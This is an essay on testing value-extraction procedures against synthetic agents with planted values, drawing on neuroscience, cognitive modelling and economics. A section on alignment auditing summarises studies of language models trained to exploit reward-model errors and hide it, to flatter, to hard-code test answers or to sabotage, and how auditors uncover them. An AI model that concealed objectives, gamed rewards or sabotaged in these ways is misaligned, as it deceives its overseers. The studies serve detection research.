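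Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that tasks requiring a single operation would have made the removals more informative. Still, most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It is deterministic and far smaller than a human brain, and they had all the data they wanted.

The simulated chip is the kind of complete causal model that Ku's code takes as input, so the experiment shows that having such a model is not enough to know what it computes. The experiment doesn't test Ku's procedure, which compares whole decision algorithms instead of looking for correlations. However, any version that could handle 3,510 transistors would need shortcuts, and might fail in similar ways.

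Neuroscientists have faced a related problem when looking for values in real brains. Many studies reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the value of each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity can falsely produce this result. An action's value changes gradually as an animal learns, so a neuron whose activity happens to drift may appear to track it. The paper also found that experiments meant to separate action values from other decision-related quantities failed to do so. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) later defended the existence of such representations, but a real brain, unlike a synthetic agent, has no planted values against which to check the answer.

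### Replies to the chip experiment

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster points out that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulating the chip's parts. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and record its output, then do the same with small groups to learn the logic gates, and then with adders. Together with the wiring diagram, these recordings might reveal the full hierarchy. Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain has such modules.

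Removing several parts at once is another improvement. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network that scored 337 on average at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random play. Deleting node 0 had little effect, but deleting only that node's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. They then removed many combinations of nodes and calculated each node's *Shapley value*, its average contribution across those combinations. By this measure, node 0 was the most important.

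Removing an agent's parts one at a time can miss parts that back each other up. Suppose a simulated agent chooses where to eat lunch, and two of its cells each record a preference for noodles. Either cell is enough to send the agent to the noodle bar, so removing just one changes nothing, and neither appears to matter. If an experimenter removes both in a random order, only the second removal changes the agent's choice. Each cell is removed second half the time, so each gets half the credit.

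However, this method can't discover what an agent values, because it needs a score for how well the network is doing. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the game's points. An experimenter who already knows the goal can use the method to find the parts of the network that serve it.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the chip study by asking for a formal definition of success. Jonas and Kording could check their results against a textbook description of the chip, but none exists for a brain. Ku's criteria for a decision algorithm are an attempt at such a definition for one kind of description.

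In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) objects to testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Researchers who know the right answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and may end up with methods that find only the tidy mechanisms they expected. Lindsay prefers to test methods on trained neural networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does and whose workings nobody designed. A method would succeed if it led to a hypothesis about the network that further experiments confirmed.

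Lindsay's concern applies to any recovery test whose author also adjusts the extraction procedure. But confirming predictions can't fully replace planted values, because a bias and a taste can lead to the same predictions. A better remedy is to hide the planted values from whoever runs the procedure, as researchers do in auditing games with language models.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a language model without telling them its objective. The model exploited errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and concealed this. Three of the teams discovered the objective.

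In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how to plant such an objective. They first trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as scoring answers higher for including film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these errors. The model came to exploit those five as well, so it had learned something more general than the specific errors it was trained to exploit. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

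After this training, questioning almost never got the model to confess. Marks and colleagues had found two indirect methods that sometimes worked on their model. It revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant". Both methods failed on the replication.

The replication used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. One of the most active features responded when the model exploited an error and when it read the documents describing those errors. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew the objective when they examined the feature, and they ran no auditing game, so they could not say whether this clue would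 have helped someone who didn't know it.

Anthropic, the AI company behind the original game, later gave the same task to an AI agent. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another process combined the findings of many agents. Tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were both key to winning. The training data records how the objective was planted, and a value-extraction specification for humans would have no such record. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

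### What internals add to questioning

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading a model's internals helps an auditor, using 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, by a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was correct.

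The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not use the target's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that used internals clearly helped with only one of the four kinds of model, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. For these models, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models trained on conversations and given the weaker training against confession, and they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models given the stronger training.

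Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Some models cheated at programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. In other models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the same tool and 1 of 16 without it. The figure was 15 of 16 with two tools that did not use the models' internals.

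A tool that reads a model's internals may seem useful only because the auditor did not ask the model the right questions. To control for this, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten facts about a case. For example, a model might approve a request only if logging was off and the estimated risk was high. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

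The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. This is hard even if the auditor knows the threshold for every fact. With three relevant facts, more than 7,000 rules would approve half of the eight possible combinations, but ten yes-or-no decisions can distinguish at most 1,024. When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for reading internals. When explanations were false or missing, the best tools, which estimated how strongly each fact influenced the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected which facts the model was reading about, not which ones it used.

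Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can improve the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has. If a model's explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero, and even a perfect tool can't improve accuracy.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four methods of reading internals on models trained in different ways to show the same behaviours. Success varied greatly with the training method and was substantially lower than earlier work had suggested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer clinical questions. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Auditors without access to internals did better when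 a model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

Few of these tests measure false alarms. An exception is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in which a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The two harmless models are a small set of controls, but they serve the same purpose as the agents without values proposed earlier for recovery tests.

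### Planting numerical preferences

Numerical weights are a closer equivalent to planted values. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to hidden weights on the options' attributes. The weights estimated from the models' choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87. Even before being trained to report anything, both models could also describe the weights behind their choices, though less accurately, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50.

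Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it accurately reports the weights behind its choices, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained an open model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights on five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. Early in training, the weights estimated from the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' actual weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

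Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the new weights in the same way, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. A model's internals can therefore indicate whether its reports come from the same source as its choices, even to somebody who can't understand the reports. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the preferences themselves from the models' choices, not from their internals.

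A high correlation can also hide a serious error. Suppose the planted weights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and a method returns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is 1, but the method gave positive weights to two things the agent dislikes. An experimenter should also check the signs, or measure how well an ideal planner would do with the recovered weights.

### Inferring rewards without a planted answer

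*IR³* infers what a language model's training rewarded, and has a known reward model to compare the result with. It assumes that training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. If training raises one answer's probability from 10% to 30% and lowers another's from 50% to 25%, the first answer's inferred reward is higher by ln 3 − ln 0.5, or 1.79. In practice, a separate network learns to distinguish the trained model's answer from several of the original model's answers, and its scores serve as the inferred rewards.

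This formula, like the one for the commuter's choice between the bridge and the tunnel, can fit any change in behaviour, so the comparison with the known reward model is essential.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) infers a reward for each word from a model trained to imitate good answers. Such training uses examples and no explicit reward function, so there is no planted reward function to check the inferred rewards against. The inferred rewards also contain an extra term that cancels out over a whole answer. For example, it could add 5 to the first word's reward and subtract 3 and 2 from the next two. The total may therefore be right even if the rewards for individual words are not.

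*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of politeness. Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing", which is kinder than "terrible" but still informative. The method uses many such choices to infer how much weight a language model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a certain balance of the two.

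Murthy and colleagues had no known weights to compare their estimates against in these models, but they could tell the models which goal to pursue. When they asked a model to be informative, its inferred weight on information rose, and when they asked it to make people feel good, that weight fell. These tests could show whether the weight moved in the expected direction, but not whether its value was correct. They suggest applying the method to models trained to flatter, which would be a stronger check.

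*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a technique that could give experimenters a more complete set of known preferences to test against. It trains a language model to choose each outcome in a pair as often as a target group would, such as a simulated citizens' assembly. If the group prefers the first outcome 70% of the time, the training pushes the model's probability of choosing it towards 70%. After checking that the training had worked, an experimenter could test whether an extraction procedure recovers the group's preferences.

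### From a planted feature to a utility function

An auditor who correctly reports that a model favours Russia has found the planted behaviour, but a utility function would also have to include how much the model would sacrifice to favour Russia. The same report would be correct for a model that only chooses kinder adjectives and for one that invents statistics.

The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the behaviour expresses a value. The behaviours in *AuditBench* include caring strongly about animal welfare, which sounds like a preference, and inventing citations, which may just be an error. Both count as hidden behaviours, so the auditor gets full credit for describing either. A value-extraction specification would have to include the first in the model's utilities and determine whether the second belongs in the utilities or the planner.

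The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues comes closer, because they planted a complete utility function for each character's choices. But they built into the estimation method which five attributes mattered and that their effects added up, and they planted no bias. A harder version would train the model to give extra weight to whichever attribute comes first in the description, then test whether the procedure can separate this habit from the character's preferences. As with the cake-and-salad agent, the experimenter would also need to plant something that makes the habit a mistake by the agent's own standards.

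## What would success or failure on toy agents show about the full specification?

Suppose someone cuts Ku's specification down to a computable size, runs it on a set of small agents written with known values, and recovers those values for every agent. This would show that the code is consistent enough to get from a brain's causal model to a ranking of outcomes, and that the procedure can work on at least one class of agents.

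Either success or failure would be a new result. In the comments on *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku recalls that components that had seemed easy to define often needed more philosophical work. Ku found fewer of these gaps over time and eventually could find none, but fewer than half of the procedures have an automated test. A complete run would show, for example, whether the step that chooses a decision algorithm always gives the next step something it can use. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, so a pass would be a concrete case in which Ku's criteria and the agent's internals make up for this limit.

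A procedure that succeeds in all twenty of twenty attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 14% among agents of the same kind (at 95% confidence). Generalising from these agents to people is much riskier, because the agents may suit the procedure in ways that people do not.

### The inverse crime

Researchers who reconstruct something hidden from indirect measurements, such as an image from a scan, commit an *inverse crime* when they make a test too easy by generating synthetic data with exactly the same model that the reconstruction algorithm uses. The course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* explain that this removes the mismatch between simulation and reconstruction that real applications always have. For example, according to the textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, using the same computational grid for both steps sometimes gives a perfect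 reconstruction from noise-free data. The chapter still recommends starting with simulated data, because the source of an error is hard to find in real measurements.

An experimenter could easily test Ku's specification on an agent that shares its assumptions. The procedure looks for credences, preferences and choice rules, and an experimenter who knows this will probably write an agent with one module for probabilities, another for utilities, and a rule that combines them. The procedure then finds a structure that the experimenter put there, but a brain may contain nothing so neatly arranged.

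The crime also makes a method's confidence look trustworthy. Chan and colleagues note that if the simulated agents come from the observer's own model, the average log loss equals the average uncertainty in the observer's conclusions. The observer is then right as often as it expects to be, even if the model describes people badly. The earlier lunch walker did not fit the observer's model, and after one walk the observer's log loss was 3.05, while its uncertainty on the same scale was only 0.19.

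Colton and Kress, who coined the term "inverse crime", advised researchers to generate data with a program that has "no connection" to the one being tested. Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, replies that committing the crime can be useful because it can reveal that a problem has several solutions even under ideal conditions. In Wirgin's example, a wave hits a flat mirror head-on, and the task is to work out the mirror's position from the reflection. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection unchanged. Suppose the mirror is at 0.3 metres and the observer knows only that it is between 0 and 1. A wavelength of 0.4 metres allows positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while a wavelength of 0.5 metres allows 0.05, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8, so only 0.3 fits both measurements.

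Wirgin also shows that an estimate can be unique but wrong when the data come from a different model than the one used for the reconstruction. Suppose the data depend on a quantity φ through a₁φ + a₂φ², but the reconstruction leaves out the squared term. The estimate is then φ + (a₂/a₁)φ². If φ is 0.6 and a₂ is half of a₁, the estimate is 0.78, which is 30% too high.

A recovery test can begin with agents that fit the procedure perfectly, as long as it doesn't end there. On these agents, the experimenter should ask for every top-scoring answer instead of just one. If there is more than one, the procedure needs more evidence or another criterion. The experimenter can then make the agents fit less well step by step, for example by spreading each utility over several cells, and later by letting an agent learn its choices instead of programming them directly. The point at which recovery fails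 is more informative than a single passed test.

Making the agents more realistic leaves the experimenter less sure of the correct answer. An experimenter who writes a utility of 4 for noodles into an agent knows that the agent has that value, but one who trains an agent by rewarding it for reaching noodles knows only what the training rewarded. The trained agent may have learned to follow the smell of broth, in which case it would ignore a cold noodle salad.

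### Borrowing from cognitive modelling

Psychologists know this problem from parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls even a successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the process behind human behaviour is probably much more complex than any model. Following its advice can make a recovery test harder and more informative.

One recommendation is to look for correlations among the quantities the procedure recovers. Suppose an experimenter writes a hundred agents and chooses the strength of each agent's taste for cake independently of the strength of its bias. If the procedure finds weaker biases wherever it finds stronger tastes, its errors in one estimate are compensating for its errors in the other, though its estimates may still be accurate on average.

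Another is to model influences that are of no interest in themselves. In one simulation in *Ten simple rules*, agents learned which of two slot machines paid better, but also favoured the left one. When the fitted model left out this bias, it recovered the agents' learning rates and noise much less accurately. A test of a value-extraction procedure could likewise give agents a habit of turning left, and check whether the procedure wrongly reports it as a preference about where to eat.

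The range of agents also matters. Psychologists can match their simulations to parameters previously estimated from real people. Nobody has run Ku's specification on a person, so an experimenter has no such estimates. For a completely new model, the paper advises simulating as wide a range as possible to find where recovery works.

Parameter recovery assumes that the experimenter has the right kind of model. *Model recovery* tests whether the method can tell different kinds apart. The experimenter simulates data from every model under consideration, fits every model to each data set, and records which one fits best. The results form a *confusion matrix*, which shows how often data from one model are best fit by another.

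Peysakhovich (2019) ran a small experiment along these lines in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*. Each simulated agent has a fast system 1, which assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, and a deliberate system 2, which wants to stick to a diet and assigns them −1 and 1. System 2 chooses, but incurs a penalty for overruling system 1. A *naive* system 1 expects future choices to follow its own preferences, whereas a *sophisticated* one expects them to be a compromise between the two systems.

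The agents walked around a grid containing one donut and one smoothie. Peysakhovich then inferred their rewards under three assumptions about how they planned. In the table, "correct" means the method found that system 2 prefers kale.

| Assumption about the agent | Agents with a naive system 1 | Agents with a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with one reward function | Wrong | Wrong |
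| Two systems, naive system 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated system 1 | Correct order | Correct |

An experimenter who tested each two-system method only on its own kind of agent would have seen both succeed. Only the mixed tests show that the method with the naive assumption is fragile. A test of Ku's specification could similarly use agents based on several theories of mind, including ones Ku rejects, and compare Ku's procedure with rival procedures on all of them.

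Model recovery still finds only the best of the models under consideration, which *Ten simple rules* calls "the elephant in the room". It recommends simulating the winning model to see whether it behaves like the original agent. In one example, an agent learns which of two options is rewarded, and the rewards later swap. A model that repeats past choices fits the agent's choices better than one that responds to wins and losses. When simulated, however, the repeating model cannot adapt to the swap because it ignores rewards. An experimenter can test an extracted decision algorithm in the same way, by running it in a new town alongside the original agent. This can reveal a badly wrong model, but it cannot reveal a wrong division between values and biases if the correct division predicts the same choices.

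### What simplified agents leave out

To run the test, the experimenter has to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable and simplify other parts of the specification. A pass is therefore evidence about the simplified version and provides little evidence about the original.

Experimenters can reduce this weakness by measuring how the error rate changes with the agent's size, instead of only a pass rate. Suppose the procedure ranks 1% of pairs of outcomes wrongly for agents with three cells, 2% with four, 4% with five and 8% with six. With a pass mark of 90%, all four sizes pass. But the error doubles with each added cell, and at that rate it would reach 64% with nine cells. If the error instead stayed at 1%, the experimenters would have some reason to expect the approximations to stay accurate for slightly larger agents. The trend would still be weak evidence about a brain,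 which differs from a toy agent in much more than size.

A more basic difference is that a synthetic agent has a utility function because someone put one there, while humans may not have a clean one at all. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* suggests that preferences are part of our model of a person, not something to read off the brain. The commenter imagines a new superintelligence that first meets a human with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. It might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it had first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy children, even though the brains are much the same in both cases.

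Even if Ku is right that preferences are real states of the brain, a person might have several sets of states that fit the role of a utility function about equally well. Peysakhovich's agents are useful for testing this case because they have two reward functions. An experimenter could also write an agent in which neither system has overall control, so that different situations activate different preferences. The procedure should then report that several descriptions fit equally well. If it instead returns a single ranking with high confidence, it will probably do the same with a person whose preferences have no single order.

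### Who writes the answer key?

Experimenters can disagree about what a synthetic agent values even when they agree on every line of its code. Peysakhovich explicitly assumes that system 2's utility is the agent's true utility. In the experiment, the penalty for overruling system 1 is five times the reward that system 1 gives up. If the experimenter instead counted both systems' rewards, with system 1 weighted by five, a donut eaten now would be worth −1 + 5 = 4 and a smoothie 1. The rational method's conclusion that the agent likes donuts would then be correct.

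Economists have a more developed version of this disagreement. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. Evans and colleagues would explain this with a planner that overvalues immediate rewards. Gul and Pesendorfer explain it with a stable preference over menus, in which the value of menu A is

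U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is the *commitment utility*, which ranks dishes when each is the only one available, and v is the *temptation utility*. The person chooses the dish with the highest u + v. If this is not the most tempting dish, they lose the difference in v between the two, which is called the cost of self-control.

Suppose u is 4 for the vegetarian dish and 1 for the hamburger, while v is 0 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger. When both are available, the person compares the sums u + v, which are 4 and 3, and takes the vegetarian dish, but the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2. If v for the hamburger rises to 5, the sums are 4 and 6, and the person gives in and takes the hamburger. The menu is then worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

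An experimenter who considers the craving a bias would record 4 and 1 as the person's values and put the craving in the planner. One who follows Gul and Pesendorfer would include the craving in the person's preferences. A third might treat the morning self and the lunchtime self as separate people and count a change as an improvement only if it harms neither. The three would disagree about the effect of removing the hamburger from the menu.

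| How the experimenter sees the craving | If the person would resist the hamburger | If the person would give in |
|---|---|---|
| A bias | No effect | Improves lunch from 1 to 4 |
| Part of a stable preference | Improves lunch from 2 to 4 | Improves lunch from 1 to 4 |
| The preference of a separate lunchtime self | No effect | Helps one self and harms the other |

More behavioural data may not show whether a temptation is a bias or part of a preference. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that their model can reproduce the behaviour of time-inconsistent agents in any finite decision problem. They do offer a way to detect temptation. If someone would rather commit in advance to a larger, later reward than keep the option of a smaller, sooner one, the smaller reward tempts them. Like the lunch agent's choice to cover the cake, this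 choice reveals something about the agent's own standards. But time-inconsistent models also predict that people will restrict their own options, so the choice is consistent with both interpretations.

The two approaches also judge policies differently. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that their model is wrong if it implies that smokers should prefer a higher cigarette tax but smokers vote against it. Economists who use time-inconsistent models usually judge a policy by the person's initial preferences, so they may find that a tax benefits smokers even if the smokers would never choose it.

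*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a paper on welfare economics, describes building a complete model that specifies a person's underlying judgements separately from the cognitive processes involved in choosing, an approach that often appeals to economists at first. A synthetic agent has this separation because the experimenter wrote both parts. With a human, the economist has to decide where the judgements end and the cognitive processes begin, and the experimenters above disagree about this.

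In Ku's theory, the person's own higher-order preferences determine whether to discount the craving or to count the discomfort of resisting it. Passing a test on an agent with such preferences would show that the code follows Ku's theory, but someone with a different theory of what is good for a person could mark the same answer wrong. The experimenter should therefore report whether the result would change under another reasonable answer key.

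The status of the planted values is a metaethical question, one about what makes something valuable or right. One commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* preferred Christiano's proposal because it depends on fewer metaethical assumptions. The commenter also asked what Ku's algorithm would do if competition for social status made many people want to lock in their moral views against further reflection. Ku answered that the theory avoids such distortions and follows correct reasoning from people's fundamental norms.

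An experimenter could give a synthetic agent a wish to freeze, but would have to label that wish either a distortion caused by the agent's peers or one of the agent's fundamental norms. If the code's output matches the label, the test shows that the code can apply the experimenter's distinction, but provides no evidence that the distinction is the right one for people.

Ku suggests other checks for the theory itself, such as comparing it with our concept of "ought" and asking the AI to show its work. People could judge that work alongside the AI's answers to unrelated philosophical problems. Ku would not simply treat human moral opinion as the correct answer, because in hindsight even history's most virtuous people had serious moral flaws.

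### Finding the cause of a failure

If the code returns the wrong values, the fault may be in the approximation, the test agent, the code or the specification. The quickest way to narrow this down is to compare how the planted values and the returned values score on the procedure's own criteria.

If the planted answer scores higher than the one the search returned, the search failed to find it, which can happen even when the scoring is correct. Peysakhovich found that improving an answer in small local steps led to very poor solutions, so he used a global search. *Ten simple rules* recommends starting the search from many random points and checking whether the best score stops improving. For a tiny agent, the experimenter can avoid the problem by scoring every candidate, as Chan and colleagues did in their smallest worlds.

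If the wrong answer scores higher, a better search will not help. The experimenter should first calculate a few scores by hand, or have someone else rewrite the scoring code from the written definition. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a bug or the definition is ambiguous. An ambiguity would be a minor failure of the specification, since its main advantage over ordinary philosophical prose is precision.

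Next, the experimenter can change the language used to measure description length. If the planted values are selected in some languages but not in others, the full specification has the same problem as the approximation until somebody chooses a language for it. By contrast, if the result changes when the experimenter simulates all continuations instead of a sample, the sample caused the failure.

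To check the agent, the experimenter can give its code to several people who have not seen the result and ask them what it values under the agreed answer key. If they disagree, the agent is a poor test case. They may also notice that the code doesn't do what its author intended. For example, someone might write an agent that is supposed to regret smoking, but never connect its regret to the part that represents cigarettes.

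If the failure persists after these checks, the experimenter can remove Ku's desiderata one at a time to find which is responsible. The table gives invented scores for four readings of an agent with a planted bias. *Coverage* is Ku's requirement that a decision algorithm should explain as much of the brain as possible.

| Reading | Compression | Rationality | Coverage | Total | Total without rationality |
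|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted values and bias | 7 | 6 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Bias treated as a taste | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 | 15 |
| Planted values reversed | 7 | 0 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| A single reflex | 9 | 10 | 2 | 21 | 11 |

With all three criteria, the procedure wrongly treats the bias as a taste. Removing compression does not change this, and removing coverage makes the single reflex win with 19 points. Removing rationality puts the planted reading at the top, but tied with its exact opposite. The rationality criterion therefore causes the error, but without it the procedure cannot choose between those two readings.

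Here a smaller weight on rationality would be enough. The planted reading wins at any weight above zero and below a quarter of the original. *Ten simple rules* similarly suggests that, when model recovery fails, researchers check whether the method penalises extra parameters in the wrong way, since different penalties are correct under different assumptions.

This agent helped determine the new weight, so the repair needs testing on agents that had no influence on that weight. If each new group of agents requires a different weight, the problem is more serious, because nobody will know which weight to use for a human.

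### When a failure is a counterexample

Ku wrote the specification for adult human brains, so a defender could say that failure on a three-cell agent is irrelevant. Whether this reply is fair depends on what the agent lacks.

The reply is reasonable if the agent lacks something that adult humans have and the specification relies on. Ku's method for weighing continuations uses higher-order preferences, so it has no input if the agent has none. If an agent, like the earlier two-cell brain, does no causal reasoning, Ku's theory already predicts that the code will not find a preference for noodles.

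The reply is weaker if the agent has all the relevant features and differs from a human only in size or material. On Ku's functionalist view, a synthetic state that plays the role of a preference should count as one. Ku also makes claims about the simplest systems with beliefs and desires, which suggests that the theory of mental content is meant to apply beyond humans. A defender of the theory therefore can't exclude every simple agent from its scope.

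The experimenter can test the defender's reply by adding the missing features one at a time. Suppose the procedure mistakes a very simple agent's bias for a taste. The experimenter gives the agent a model of what causes its sensations, then a memory, then a wish to be free of the bias. If the error disappears once the agent has the wish, the defender was right that the first agent lacked something important. If the error remains after every addition, the defender needs to name another feature of human brains that would prevent it.

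A failure is a counterexample to the specification's general method if it persists under exact calculation, the agent has every feature the theory requires, and the answer key follows from the theory itself. It is also strong evidence that the method would fail on humans if human brains probably share its cause. In the invented example above, the cause was a large reward for interpretations that make the agent rational. Human brains also have biases that an interpreter could describe as tastes, so the same error could occur with humans. A defender could still argue that a brain's richer internal structure would count against the wrong interpretation, and could try to show this with a more detailed agent.

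If defenders of a specification dismiss its failures on simple agents as no evidence about humans, they can't count its successes on those agents as evidence either. The fairest arrangement is for defenders and critics to agree before the test which agents are within scope.

A counterexample would not necessarily end the project, since Ku designed the specification so that others could replace its parts. Ku hopes that such a change would be more like replacing Newtonian mechanics, which is still a good approximation, than like replacing phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. Adjusting the weight on rationality would be a change of the Newtonian kind. But if the agents' internals did not tend to favour the planted values under any combination of weights, the idea of finding values through the best decision algorithm would itself be in doubt.

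### How much a result should change someone's mind

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the full specification gives the right values for humans. They expect a cut-down version to pass an easy recovery test with a probability of 95% if the specification is right and 80% if it is wrong. A wrong specification passes so often because the agents suit the procedure and lack the features that would make it fail on people. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the specification is right after a pass is

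(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 12%.

After a failure it is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.005 / 0.185 ≈ 3%.

The pass barely changes the person's confidence, while the failure cuts it by almost three quarters. These figures are illustrative, and other tests would have different effects.

| Test | Chance of passing if right | Chance of passing if wrong | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
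|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy agents | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Hard agents by independent authors | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Crude approximation | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Agents already used to adjust the procedure | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The hard test is more informative because a wrong specification rarely passes it, even though a right one also fails it more often than the easy test. It could include agents based on rival theories, pairs of agents that differ only in their internals, and agents with no values. Passing it multiplies the odds that the specification is right by 8, compared with about 1.2 for the easy test. About twelve independent passes on the easy test would have the same effect, but tests on similar agents are not independent.

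With the crude approximation, neither success nor failure changes the person's confidence in the specification much. A failure lowers it only to 8%, because the approximation often fails even when the specification is right. Isolating the causes of a failure therefore makes the result more informative, as well as making the fault easier to repair.

A simulation in *Ten simple rules* shows the same pattern with five models of how people choose between slot machines. The simplest model, random choice, always fitted best when it had generated the data. But it also often fitted best when noisy versions of the other models had generated the data, so when it fitted best, there was only a 54% chance that it was the true model. The most complex model was the best fit to its own data only 30% of the time. However, it was almost never the best fit to data from the others, so when it fitted best, there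 was a 97% chance that it was the true model.

The calculation so far treats the specification as a single claim. Suppose the person's 10% combines a 50% chance that Ku's metaethical theory is correct with a 20% chance that the procedure works if the theory is correct. A recovery test bears only on the second part. A pass on the hard test raises the 20% to 67%, but the 50% stays the same, so overall confidence rises to 33% instead of 47%. Passing more recovery tests cannot raise the total above 50% unless the person also finds a reason to think the theory is right about what people value.
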